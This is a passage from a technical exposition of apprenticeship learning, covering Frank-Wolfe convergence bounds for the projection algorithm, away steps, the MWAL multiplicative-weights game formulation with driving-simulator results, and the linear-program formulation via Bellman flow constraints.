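In 1956 Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method that needs only this operation. At the current point x, it replaces h with its tangent, finds the corner y where the tangent is lowest, and moves part of the way from x to y. The new point stays in the region because a convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A line search sets the step length by finding where h is lowest on the segment.

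The gradient of h at x is x − μ_E. Putting this into Frank-Wolfe gives the projection algorithm line by line:

| Frank-Wolfe | Projection algorithm |
|---|---|
| Current point x | Running point μ̄ |
| Downhill direction −∇h(x) | Weights w = μ_E − μ̄ |
| Corner y that maximises −∇h(x)·y | μ_new, from the best response to w |
| Line search for the step size | α = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖₂² |
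| x ← x + α(y − x) | μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ_new − μ̄) |

The name "projection algorithm" is a little unfortunate, since the algorithm projects only onto lines and its main advantage is that it never has to project onto K.

The standard theory of Frank-Wolfe then bounds the number of iterations by a constant times k/((1 − γ)²ε²), without Abbeel and Ng's logarithm. The proof in the previous section shows where the logarithm came from. With d for the current distance and R = √k/(1 − γ), it established that

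(new distance)² ≤ d² − d⁴/R²,

and then treated every step as if it made only as much progress as a step at distance ε. Steps taken further out do better. Let a_n be the squared distance after n iterations. Then

1/a_{n+1} ≥ 1/( a_n(1 − a_n/R²) ) ≥ 1/a_n + 1/R².

So 1/a_n grows by at least 1/R² per iteration. It starts at 1/R² or more, which gives a_n ≤ R²/(n + 1), and the distance is at most ε once

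n ≥ k/((1 − γ)²ε²) − 1.

The bound falls from about 1,060 iterations to 199 for the three-action example with ε = 1, and from about 424,000 to 40,000 for the 2004 grids.

When μ_E is only an estimate, the distance to it may never fall to ε. Frank-Wolfe also gives a better stopping rule for this case. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2015), in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants*, point out that the gap −∇h(x)·(y − x) is an upper bound on how far h(x) is above its minimum. In apprenticeship learning, the gap is the amount by which the best response y beats the current mixture x under w. Once it is at most ε², the mixture is within ε of x*, the best achievable point.

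### Experts on the boundary

How fast the projection algorithm converges depends on where the expert is. Suppose K contains a ball of radius r around μ_E. The solver can then reach a point r beyond the expert in the direction of w, so the best response beats the expert under w by at least r·d. Putting this into the previous section's proof gives

(new distance)² ≤ d²(1 − r²/R²).

The distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every iteration, so the number of iterations grows only with log(1/ε). This is a linear rate of convergence.

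No such ball exists if the expert's policy is optimal under some nonzero w. No policy then has a higher value under w, but any point reached by a small step from μ_E in the direction of w would. That point must be outside K, so μ_E is on the boundary. Zahavy and colleagues considered moving the target slightly inwards by mixing the expert's feature expectations with those of a random policy. They rejected the idea because a sampled estimate of μ_E may be outside K, at an unknown distance and in an unknown direction.

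If the expert in the three-action example instead plays A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, its feature expectations are (6,4), on the edge between always-A and always-B, and it is optimal under w = (0.5, 0.5). Starting from always-C, the projection algorithm again alternates between A and B. After twelve updates it is 0.94 away from the expert, compared with 0.23 for the interior expert at (5,3). It would need roughly 1,150 updates to get within 0.1.

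This zig-zagging is typical of Frank-Wolfe. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi cite results from around 1970 showing that, under some regularity conditions, the error in h can't shrink much faster than 1/n when the optimum is on a face of the polytope. Since h is half the squared distance, reaching a distance of ε then takes about 1/ε² iterations, so a sharper analysis of the same algorithm wouldn't improve this bound much.

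### Away steps

Convergence is slow in the example because of C, whose share shrinks only when the method moves toward other corners. In 1970 Wolfe proposed letting the method also move directly away from a bad corner. In apprenticeship learning, each iteration of Wolfe's version works as follows.

1. Set w = μ_E − μ̄ and find the best response, μ_new. Its advantage over the mixture is w·(μ_new − μ̄).
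2. Among the policies in the mixture, find the one with the lowest value under w, μ_low. The mixture's advantage over it is w·(μ̄ − μ_low).
3. If the best response's advantage is larger, move towards μ_new as before. Otherwise take an away step, μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ̄ − μ_low), with α chosen by line search.

An away step changes the low policy's probability from p to (1 + α)p − α and multiplies every other policy's probability by 1 + α. The low policy's new probability can't be negative, so α can be at most p/(1 − p). At that value, the policy drops out of the mixture. Finding μ_low takes only one dot product for each policy in the mixture.

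The table gives the distance to the expert at (6,4) after each update.

| Update | Projection | With away steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start (C) | 7.21 | 7.21 |
| 1 | 4.00 (towards A) | 4.00 (towards A) |
| 2 | 2.06 (towards B) | 2.06 (towards B) |
| 3 | 1.75 (towards A) | 0.14 (away from C) |
| 4 | 1.54 (towards B) | 0 (away from B) |

At the third update, A scores 7.1 higher than the mixture under w, but C scores 10.6 lower, so the algorithm moves away from C and removes it from the mixture. This puts the mixture on the same edge as the expert, and one more step along that edge reaches the expert.

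Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi proved that Frank-Wolfe with away steps has a linear rate on any polytope, wherever the optimum is, if the function is smooth and strongly convex, as h is. For apprenticeship learning, Zahavy and colleagues derive that the amount by which h exceeds its minimum shrinks at least as fast as exp(−ρn), where

ρ = (1 − γ)²C²/(8k)

and C is a constant that depends on the shape of K. With an exact μ_E, the distance is therefore at most ε after

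n = 16k/((1 − γ)²C²) · ln( √k/((1 − γ)ε) )

iterations. Halving ε adds a fixed number of iterations, where the earlier bound would quadruple. Methods based on no-regret algorithms can't do better than 1/ε².

### The constant in the linear rate

C is the facial distance of K, which is the smallest distance between any face of the polytope (a corner, edge, side and so on) and any mixture of the corners not on that face. For the triangle in the example, C is 7.07, the distance from (0,0) to the opposite edge. The bound with away steps is 170 iterations for ε = 1, not much better than 199, but 317 for ε = 0.1, compared with about 20,000.

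Adding a fourth action with features (0.51, 0.51) reduces the facial distance to 0.14, because always playing it gives (5.1, 5.1), which lies 0.14 beyond the edge between A and B. The away-step bound depends on 1/C², so it grows 2,500-fold. For ε = 0.1 it is about 792,000 iterations, forty times the bound for plain Frank-Wolfe. Away steps have the better guarantee only for ε below about 0.013.

Large MDPs probably have many corners like this. Two policies that differ only in their action in one rarely visited state can give corners of K that are very close together, and C can't be larger than the distance between them. *Linearly Convergent Frank-Wolfe with Backtracking Line-Search* (2018) notes that the constant, which it uses in an equivalent form called the pyramidal width, is always positive if the number of corners is finite, but this doesn't show how large it is. Zahavy and colleagues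 left open how to bound it using properties of the MDP.

The constant of a simpler polytope that has all of K's corners and some more isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound for K's constant. It would be if adding a corner never increased the constant as long as the old corners remained corners, which Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi conjectured in 2015. Zhao (2026), in *Pyramidal Width Can Increase Under Vertex Insertion*, gives a counterexample in three dimensions, where adding a sixth corner raises the constant by 41 percent. Zhao discloses that an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, produced the counterexample and the proof strategy. The paper comes with a program that checks the result in exact arithmetic, though Zhao cautions that this doesn't replace independent expert review. The linear rate is unaffected, but finding a useful constant for a particular MDP requires another method.

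### Simulated policies and the experiments

Everything so far assumes that the learner can compute the feature expectations of its own policies exactly. A learner that only has a simulator must run each policy and average the feature totals, which makes w noisy. Zahavy and colleagues handle this with Hazan and Luo's stochastic version of Frank-Wolfe. At iteration t it averages a batch of fresh runs and uses a step size of 2/(t + 1) instead of a line search.

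The noise has to shrink along with the steps, which requires

m_t = ( G(t + 1)/(βD) )²

runs at iteration t, where G bounds the length of the sampled gradients, β measures the curvature of the function (1 for h) and D is the diameter of the polytope. Zahavy and colleagues print D² instead of D, which must be a slip, because the number of runs would then depend on the units of the features. For h, both G and D are at most √k/(1 − γ), and using this value for both gives (t + 1)² runs. That is 4 runs at the first iteration and 10,201 at the hundredth. The number of iterations is still of order 1/ε², but the total number of runs grows with its cube, or 1/ε⁶.

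They compared away steps with plain Frank-Wolfe, running each method with ten random seeds. In both domains, they estimated feature expectations from simulated runs and computed best responses with Q-learning, which learns a policy by trial and error.

| | Gridworld | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach the one rewarding cell of a 5 by 5 grid | Drive on a three-lane highway with one other car |
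| Simulated runs per estimate | 300 of 50 steps | 1,000 of 40 steps |
| Q-learning steps per best response | 300 | 1,000 |
| Iterations | 100 | 50 |

In the driving task, the reward combined speed, collisions and driving off the road. Zahavy and colleagues report a clear advantage for away steps in both domains. They plot the distance to the expert but give no table of final values. The advantage grew when they used more computation for the estimates and best responses. With so few Q-learning steps, the solver was probably some way from optimal, so the experiments are a reasonable test of robustness but a loose test of the theorem.

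Neither experiment included the max-margin algorithm, which would have been the more interesting comparison. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, point out that max-margin is the "fully corrective" variant of Frank-Wolfe, which finds the best mixture of all the collected policies at each iteration. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi had proved a linear rate for that variant too, so one of the two algorithms from 2004 already converged linearly. Max-margin also finishes the (6,4) example after adding only A and B. Zahavy and colleagues say that Abbeel and Ng had observed max-margin's faster convergence empirically, but projection did slightly better in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment.

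### A quantum version

Ambainis and Lim tried to reduce the computation in each iteration instead of the number of iterations. They first built an approximate classical version of the max-margin algorithm, which estimates feature expectations by sampling, finds w with a fast randomised classifier, and computes a nearly optimal policy from sampled transitions. Then they replaced each part with a quantum counterpart. The amounts of computation per iteration, leaving out logarithmic factors, are as follows, where ε_RL is the solver's error.

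| Version | Time per iteration |
|---|---|
| Classical | (k + \|S\|\|A\|) / ( (1 − γ)⁷ ε⁶ (ε² − ε_RL) ) |
| Quantum | (√k + \|S\|√\|A\|) / ( (1 − γ)¹⁶ ε²⁴ (ε² − ε_RL)^½ ) |

The dependence on the numbers of features and actions falls to a square root, and the dependence on the number of states stays the same. In the analysis by Ambainis and Lim, both versions need the same number of iterations.

The high powers of ε and 1 − γ come mostly from the classifier, which has to be accurate to about (1 − γ)²ε³ to keep the errors under control. The quantum classifier's running time grows with the eighth power of the inverse accuracy, which gives the exponents 16 and 24, while the classical one's grows only with the square. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a negligible ε_RL, this makes the quantum version slower by a factor of about 10²⁶, before counting the gains from the square roots. Ignoring constants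 and logarithms, those gains would offset the slowdown only with around 10⁵² features or actions. The result therefore describes how the running time scales, and gives no practical reason to run apprenticeship learning on a quantum computer.

The speedup also depends on strong assumptions about how the algorithm accesses its inputs. It must be able to read the feature table from quantum memory in superposition, meaning many entries at once. It must also be able to prepare a superposition of all possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and a superposition of a policy's actions, each in constant time. The algorithm estimates μ_E with the same technique, so it needs the expert's policy as a quantum operation. Recordings of a human driver don't provide that, although one could average them classically and store the result.

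### Other convex objectives

A policy's feature expectations are a linear function of its occupancy measure, so h is also a convex function of the occupancy measure. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* studies the general problem of minimising a convex function f(d), where d is a policy's occupancy measure scaled to sum to 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case in which f is linear.

Frank-Wolfe works for any smooth f. At every iteration, the solver gets the negative gradient of f at the current average occupancy measure d̄ as its reward, and the best response goes into the mixture. Only the reward changes between applications:

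| Goal | f(d) to minimise | Reward for the next best response |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise a known reward r | −r·d | r, every time |
| Match the expert's features | ½‖μ − μ_E‖₂² | (μ_E − μ̄)·φ(s,a) |
| Explore as evenly as possible | Σ d log d | −log d̄(s,a), up to a constant |

In the last row, the agent gets more reward for state-action pairs that its earlier policies rarely visited. In feature matching, it gets more reward for features that its earlier policies collected too little of. Both rewards change as the mixture of policies changes, and the solution is the mixture, not the policy from the last iteration.

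The 2021 paper proves that for some MDPs and convex functions f, no fixed reward has exactly the same optimal policies as f, so we can't always find the right reward once and solve a single ordinary problem. For example, exploring as evenly as possible may require a random policy, but every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy. The same problem arises in the three-action example, where only the zero reward makes the expert at (5,3) optimal.

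The guarantee requires a convex problem. The paper gives the example of DIAYN, which trains a set of policies to behave as differently from each other as possible by maximising a measure of how much their occupancy measures differ. GAIL, a neural-network method for imitating an expert, minimises the same measure. Only the minimisation is convex, so the guarantee covers GAIL's objective but not DIAYN's.

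In the first section, the Euclidean distance to the expert corresponded to the weights ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, and the largest gap in a single feature corresponded to the weights ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. Any other distance of the form ‖μ − μ_E‖ has its own set of weights, and minimising the distance is the same as playing against an opponent who picks the worst w in that set.

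## Apprenticeship learning as a two-player game

All the algorithms so far keep the learner's value from being much higher or much lower than the expert's. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, objected to the upper limit because a learner that matches a bad expert also does badly.

A learner that knows which features are good can safely do better than the expert, as the three-action example showed. Syed and Schapire turned this observation into a general method. It treats the unknown reward as an opponent's move in a game and finds the policy with the largest guaranteed margin over the expert.

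### The game and its value

The learner chooses a policy ψ, which may be mixed. An adversary chooses the reward weights w, which must be non-negative and sum to 1. The learner's payoff is its lead over the expert under these weights,

w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E,

and the adversary's payoff is the negative of this, so the game is zero-sum. The adversary is a device for finding a policy that does well under every allowed reward, because the learner can't tell which of them is the true one. Features may now take any value between −1 and 1.

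The game value is the largest lead that the learner can secure whatever the adversary does:

v* = max over ψ of [ min over w of ( w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ) ].

Under any allowed w, the learner's lead is a weighted average of its leads on the individual features, and an average is never below the smallest of the numbers in it. The adversary therefore does best by putting all its weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest, and

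v* = max over ψ of [ min over i of ( μ_i(ψ) − μ_E,i ) ].

In other words, the learner makes its smallest lead as large as possible. A negative v* would make this useless, because even the best policy could then do worse than the expert under some rewards. Copying the expert gives a lead of zero on every feature, which seems to settle the matter, but Syed and Schapire's learner can only mix deterministic policies, and the expert may randomise at every step. They used von Neumann's minimax theorem instead. It says that the value of such a game is the same whichever player moves first, so

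v* = min over w of [ max over ψ of w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

Now the adversary chooses its weights w first, and the learner plays a best response. Every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so this best response is worth at least as much as the expert's policy. The bracket is therefore at least zero for every w, so v* ≥ 0.

The bracket is also the amount by which the expert falls short of optimal under w, so v* is the expert's smallest shortfall across all allowed rewards. It is zero if some allowed reward makes the expert optimal. Otherwise it is positive, and some policy collects more of every feature than the expert.

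The expert at (5,3) in the three-action example illustrates the second case. This expert is optimal only under the zero reward, whose weights don't sum to 1. A learner with feature expectations (x,y) leads the expert by x − 5 on the first feature and y − 3 on the second. Since x + y is at most 10, these leads sum to at most 2, so the smaller is at most 1. It equals 1 only at (6,4), which the learner reaches by playing A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. The game value is therefore 1.

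The adversary's best weights are (½,½), under which always-A and always-B are each worth 5 and the expert is worth 4. Any other weights raise the value of one of the two policies. Under (0.6,0.4), for instance, always-A is worth 6 and the expert 4.2, so the learner's lead grows from 1 to 1.8.

The learner at (6,4) earns exactly 1 more than the expert under every allowed reward. If only A earns reward, the learner earns 6 and the expert earns 5. Always playing A would earn 10 in that case, but the learner doesn't do this because it would earn nothing if only B earned reward.

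### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

A single linear program can solve a small zero-sum game, but this game's payoff table is too large for that. It has one row for each feature and one column for each deterministic policy, which makes 4^16,384 columns for the gridworlds in the 2004 experiments. Syed and Schapire therefore used a method that Freund and Schapire had published in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). The method lists only one player's options, here the k features, and uses an MDP solver to compute the other player's best responses.

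The resulting algorithm is called MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. With n for the number of iterations, it runs as follows.

1. Estimate μ_E from the demonstrations and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / n)).
2. Give each feature a weight of 1.
3. Divide the weights by their sum to get w.
4. Use the solver to find the best response to w.
5. Compute the feature expectations μ_new of this policy and give each feature i a score, x_i = ( (1 − γ)(μ_new,i − μ_E,i) + 2 ) / 4.
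6. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β raised to the power x_i. Go back to step 3 until there have been n iterations.
7. Return the mixed policy that draws each of the n policies with probability 1/n.

The score in step 5 is the new policy's lead over the expert on feature i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A score of ½ means the policy and the expert collect equal amounts of the feature. Since β is below 1, step 6 shrinks the weights of features with higher scores more. After step 3 rescales the weights, more of the total weight is on the features where the learner is behind. A larger n brings β closer to 1, so the weights change less in each round.

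In each iteration, MWAL and the projection algorithm perform the same two computationally intensive steps, computing the best response and computing its feature expectations. MWAL chooses the weights differently, and it needs no quadratic program to find the final mixture because it gives every policy equal probability.

The table shows MWAL on the three-action example with n = 5, which gives β = 0.655. In the first iteration, always-A and always-B tie, and we assume the solver returns always-A.

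| Iteration | Weights | Best response | Its leads over the expert | Mixture so far | Mixture's smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.500, 0.500) | A | (5, −3) | (10, 0) | −3 |
| 2 | (0.479, 0.521) | B | (−5, 7) | (5, 5) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.511, 0.489) | A | (5, −3) | (6.67, 3.33) | 0.33 |
| 4 | (0.489, 0.511) | B | (−5, 7) | (5, 5) | 0 |
| 5 | (0.521, 0.479) | A | (5, −3) | (6, 4) | 1 |

After five iterations the mixture is exactly optimal. The weights are then tied again, so the cycle would repeat if the algorithm continued. The weights stay close to the equilibrium (½,½) throughout, but the policies switch between two corners of the triangle, and neither would be safe by itself. The last policy, always-A, gets no reward if only B has one. C never appears because it is worth zero under any weights, and at least one of A and B is always worth more. The projection algorithm, which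 aims for (5,3), has to keep some C in its mixture.

### The guarantee

The proof treats the adversary as the player that learns. It chooses weights w_t in each iteration and loses w_t·x_t, the weighted score of the learner's new policy. The multiplicative update is a no-regret algorithm, so the adversary's average loss is nearly as low as if it had picked the best fixed weights in hindsight:

(1/n) Σ w_t·x_t ≤ min over w of (1/n) Σ w·x_t + Δ, where Δ = √(2 ln k / n) + (ln k)/n.

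This holds for any sequence of scores between 0 and 1. To turn scores back into leads, subtract ½ from the averages on both sides, which changes nothing because the weights sum to 1, and multiply by 4/(1 − γ). Write μ_t for the feature expectations of the policy from iteration t and μ̄ for their average, which belongs to the returned mixture. Then

(1/n) Σ w_t·(μ_t − μ_E) ≤ min over w of w·(μ̄ − μ_E) + 4Δ/(1 − γ).

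Every term on the left is at least v*. The optimal policy of the game leads the expert by at least v* under any weights, including w_t, and the best response to w_t does at least as well as that policy. The minimum on the right is no larger than the mixture's lead under the true weights. Putting these together gives

V(learner) ≥ V(expert) + v* − 4Δ/(1 − γ).

The last term falls to ε after O( log k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) ) iterations, with a leading constant of 32. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, gives a longer proof that also covers approximate calculations. That proof omits the factor of 4 that comes from undoing the rescaling, but this changes only the constant, not the order.

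The bound is again far higher than the example needed. With ε = 1, it is about 2,270 iterations, while the mixture in the table reached the optimum in five.

A solver whose policies fall short of optimal by ε_P adds at most ε_P to the learner's error, and an error of ε_F in each computed feature total adds at most 2ε_F. Ambainis and Lim's bound for feature matching was stricter, requiring a solver error below ε². The bounds differ partly because MWAL's weights always sum to 1, whereas the projection algorithm's weights shrink as it nears the expert, which makes a fixed solver error matter more there. Errors in the estimate of μ_E and rewards that the features can't express also weaken the guarantee, as later sections explain.

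### Where the logarithm comes from

Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k log k, and the Frank-Wolfe analysis reduced this to k. Both measure progress by Euclidean distance, which is where the k comes from. MWAL's analysis uses relative entropy instead,

RE(w‖w_t) = Σ w_i ln( w_i / w_t,i ),

which is zero when the adversary's weights w_t equal some fixed target w and positive otherwise. From the uniform weights at the start, no target is further away than ln k, since the worst case is a target with all its weight on one feature.

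The multiplicative update changes this distance by

RE(w‖w_{t+1}) − RE(w‖w_t) = ln(1/β) w·x_t + ln( Σ w_t,i β^(x_t,i) ).

For scores between 0 and 1, β^x is at most 1 − (1 − β)x, so the sum in the last term is at most 1 − (1 − β) w_t·x_t. Its logarithm is then at most −(1 − β) w_t·x_t. Adding up all n iterations, and using the fact that the final distance can't be negative, gives

(1 − β) Σ w_t·x_t ≤ ln(1/β) Σ w·x_t + ln k.

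Dividing by n(1 − β) and substituting the β from step 1 gives the no-regret inequality. The number of features affects the inequality only through the starting distance, and each iteration depends on the largest single score instead of a sum over all the features.

The change of measure loses nothing here, because the learner only has to control its worst shortfall on a single feature.

Syed and Schapire called the reduction from k log k to log k "a tremendous savings" for large k. For small k, the constants matter more. If the features lie between 0 and 1, as Abbeel and Ng's do, MWAL's scores need to be rescaled only half as much, and the leading constant drops from 32 to 8. The table compares the resulting bounds with the Frank-Wolfe bound, omitting the common factor 1/((1 − γ)²ε²).

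| Features | Frank-Wolfe, k | MWAL, 8 ln k |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 22 |
| 64 | 64 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 74 |

MWAL has the smaller bound when there are 27 or more features. With the fifteen driving features, its main advantage is that it can outperform the expert.

### What the signs of the features contribute

The learner can exceed the expert only because it is given the sign of each weight. Abbeel and Ng's learner isn't given this information. The weights are assumed to be non-negative, so more of a feature is never worse, and the designer has to negate any harmful feature, such as a count of crashes. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) still divides the field this way, into methods that assume a linear combination of known features and methods that assume a convex combination, whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

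If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Putting weight on the negative has the same effect as giving the original a negative weight. With all k features, their negatives and one feature that is always zero, the game covers every reward that Abbeel and Ng allow. The zero feature takes up any weight left over when the absolute values of the reward's weights sum to less than 1.

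Adding the negative of each feature also turns the game back into plain feature matching. A policy that leads the expert by 2 on a feature trails by 2 on its negative, so the smaller of the two leads is never above zero. Since v* can't be negative, it must be zero. A policy that achieves v* can't trail the expert on any feature or its negative, so it must match the expert exactly on every feature.

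A single feature of unknown sign makes v* zero, even if the signs of all the others are known. Suppose that in the three-action example only the second feature might be bad. The learner then has to collect exactly 3 of it, but can collect anything from 5 to 7 of the first. Every policy between (5,3) and (7,3) has a smallest lead of zero, so they all achieve the game value. MWAL still approaches (7,3), the best of them. Always-A is worth more than always-C whenever the first feature has any weight, so C never enters the mixture.

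The benefit depends on the signs being right. If the second feature in the original example is bad, with w = (0,−1), the learner's value at (6,4) is −4, which is worse than the expert's −3. If its designer had listed collisions as bad, MWAL would try to do better than Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver by avoiding the ramming that the 2004 algorithms copied.

The scale of the features also matters. Syed asked whether a car would drive faster if its speed feature used kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour, which gives larger numbers. In the three-action example, halving the second feature changes the optimal mixture from 60 percent A and 40 percent B to about 57 and 43. The learner's lead on that feature counts for half as much, so the learner needs more B to keep its smallest lead as large as possible. A larger scale has the opposite effect, so if anything the switch to kilometres would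 make the car slower. Exact matching avoids this problem because a policy that matches a feature in one unit matches it in every unit.

### Learning without an expert

The same algorithm runs without any demonstrations if μ_E is replaced by zero. The learner then maximises its worst-case value instead of its worst-case lead,

v* = max over ψ of [ min over w of w·μ(ψ) ],

and the guarantee becomes V(learner) ≥ v* − ε after the same order of iterations. This policy is the most conservative one, since it collects as much as possible of whichever feature it collects least.

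In the three-action example, the learner without a demonstration plays A and B half the time each. Its feature expectations are (5,5), so it earns 5 under every allowed reward. The learner that saw the expert at (5,3) earns 6w₁ + 4w₂, which is more than 5 if w₁ is above 1/2 and less than 5 if w₁ is below 1/2. A demonstration therefore helps if the expert's priorities resemble the true ones, but a misleading one can leave the learner worse off than having none.

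The signs are necessary here. If the designer includes the negative of every feature and there is no expert, the safest choice in the example is always-C, which earns zero reward.

### The driving experiments

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a driving simulator similar to Abbeel and Ng's, with randomly generated traffic on a three-lane highway. They used only three features, all with known signs. The collision feature was 0 when the car was touching another car and ½ otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and ½ otherwise, and the speed feature was ½, ¾ or 1 for the three speeds. The "fast" expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The "bad" expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and left the road on purpose.

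| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both experts' results to the last digit, including the bad expert's crashes. MWAL did not imitate the bad expert, because driving at medium speed without collisions or leaving the road is better on all three features. Here v* is positive, so the theorem predicts this result. Syed and colleagues later described v* as "a kind of insurance against bad experts".

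With the fast expert, MWAL's policy still has a collision every two seconds, although a slower car could avoid them all. Speed might be the only thing that matters, in which case any slower policy would do worse than the expert. The learner therefore has to drive at top speed and can avoid only the collisions that are avoidable at that speed.

The theorem doesn't explain why the learned policy crashes less often than the expert. No policy can drive faster than the fast expert, so the smallest lead is at most zero and v* = 0. The guarantee therefore allows a policy that crashes as often as the expert does. Syed offers an explanation based on lexicographic optimality. A lexicographically optimal policy has the largest possible smallest lead, then the largest possible second-smallest lead among the policies that tie on the first, and so on. Syed proved that the multiplicative-weights algorithm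 finds such policies under certain technical assumptions about the game. A policy that matches the expert's speed with half as many collisions fits this pattern.

The same may be true of the result without an expert. Even the slowest speed gives a speed feature of ½ at every step, which is the maximum for the collision and off-road features. A slow car that avoided all collisions would therefore have the same worst-case value as the medium-speed policy that MWAL produced.

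These experiments are small, and the comparison favours MWAL because the projection algorithm had no way to use the information that collisions are bad. They also report driving statistics instead of values under a true reward. Syed and colleagues measured such values in 2008, using three experts, each optimal for one of the three features and mediocre on the other two. When the true reward was the feature the expert was optimal for, MWAL's policy equalled the expert's value in all three cases. Under 10,000 randomly drawn weightings, its average value was higher than the expert's by 19, 39 and 30 percent. When an expert is optimal for one feature, v* is zero, so these gains too go beyond the guarantee. A linear program with the same guarantee gained less in this test, though it ran much faster than MWAL in other tests.

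### Average rewards and single decisions

Discounting suits tasks in which early rewards count for more, but the average reward per step is often a better measure for systems that run indefinitely, such as a lift or climate control. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) extended MWAL to this case in *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning*. The feature expectations become long-run averages, and the update and the game stay the same. With enough samples of the expert's behaviour, the learner's average reward is at least the expert's plus v* − ε after 144 log k / ε² iterations. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² disappears because an average per step doesn't grow with the length of the run.

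The expert's averages are hard to measure because a run has to last long enough for the influence of its starting state to fade, and usually nobody knows how long that is. Zahavy and colleagues solve this with coupling from the past, a sampling technique that simulates the expert from every state at once, merges simulations that meet, and starts them further back in time until all of them end in the same state. That state is an exact sample of the expert's long-run behaviour, and the run length doesn't have to be estimated in advance. However, the expert has to act from every state, which is tedious for a human when the state space is large. Their alternative needs only two expert runs per iteration, both starting from a state that the learner's current policy visits.

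*Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* applies a similar method to a problem with no sequence of states. The learner sees questions with a correct answer to each, as when developers fine-tune a language model on examples, and must answer new questions about as well as the demonstrator. The unknown reward is the rule that determines which answers are correct. The paper assumes only that this rule belongs to a limited class, and its method needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the logarithm of the size of that class. It also shows that the usual approach, maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated answers, can fail here.

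## Apprenticeship learning as a linear program

The projection algorithm and MWAL both solve an MDP in every iteration and return a probability distribution over the policies they have collected. In 2008 Syed and colleagues replaced this loop with one linear program, whose solution gives a single stationary policy. A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software can solve it.

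The step that makes this possible is to search for an occupancy measure instead of a policy. A policy's feature expectations depend on its action probabilities in a complicated way, because each action affects which states come next. They depend on its occupancy measure x very simply:

μ_i(π) = Σ x(s,a) φ_i(s,a), summed over all state-action pairs.

So the learner can search for a good x directly, as long as it can check whether a table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy.

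### The Bellman flow constraints

Let p₀(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and P(s|s′,a′) the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The Bellman flow constraints on a table x are

Σ_a x(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′) for every state s,

and x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair. The left side counts the discounted visits to s. The right side counts the ways of getting there: a run either starts in s or moves there from some other pair (or from s itself), in which case the visit comes one step later and counts γ times as much. Adding up the equations for all states gives total = 1 + γ · total, so the entries of x sum to 1/(1 − γ), as they should.

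Every occupancy measure satisfies these constraints. Visits at step 0 contribute p₀(s). The probability of being in s at step t + 1 is the sum, over all pairs (s′,a′), of the probability of being at (s′,a′) at step t times P(s|s′,a′). Multiplying this by γᵗ⁺¹ and summing over t gives the second term. None of this depends on the policy's form, so the constraints also hold for mixed policies and for experts whose choices depend on the history.

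Conversely, every solution x is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy. Let y(s) = Σ_a x(s,a) and define the policy by

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / y(s).

Putting x(s′,a′) = π(a′|s′) y(s′) into the constraints gives

y(s) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′} y(s′) P_π(s|s′),

where P_π(s|s′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s under π. The true discounted visits of π, which we call y_π, satisfy the same equations by the first half of the proof. Let e = y − y_π. The starting probabilities cancel, so e(s) = γ Σ_{s′} e(s′) P_π(s|s′). Now take absolute values and add up over s. The probabilities of leaving s′ for each possible next state sum to 1, so

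Σ |e(s)| ≤ γ Σ |e(s)|.

Since γ is below 1, both sums must be zero. Therefore y = y_π, and multiplying by π(a|s) shows that x is the occupancy measure of π. Syed and colleagues prove the same result by showing that a certain matrix is invertible.

The division is undefined in states with y(s) = 0, a case the 2008 proof does not address. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes that any action will do in such states, because changing it leaves the occupancy measure unchanged. In practice, though, the program does not determine what a car should do in a situation that, according to the model, it will never reach.

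For a 128 by 128 grid with four actions, the flow constraints are 16,384 equations in 65,536 unknowns. If the reward is known, maximising Σ R(s,a) x(s,a) under these constraints solves the ordinary MDP. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) traces this approach to Manne's work of 1960.

### Turning a mixed policy into a stationary one

Suppose a mixed policy plays π_j with probability λ_j, and x_j is the occupancy measure of π_j. The mixture's occupancy measure is the average Σ λ_j x_j. Each x_j satisfies the linear flow constraints, so the average does too. Dividing each entry of the average by the total for its state therefore gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. This policy has the same value as the mixture under every reward function of the state and action, whether or not the reward is linear in the features.

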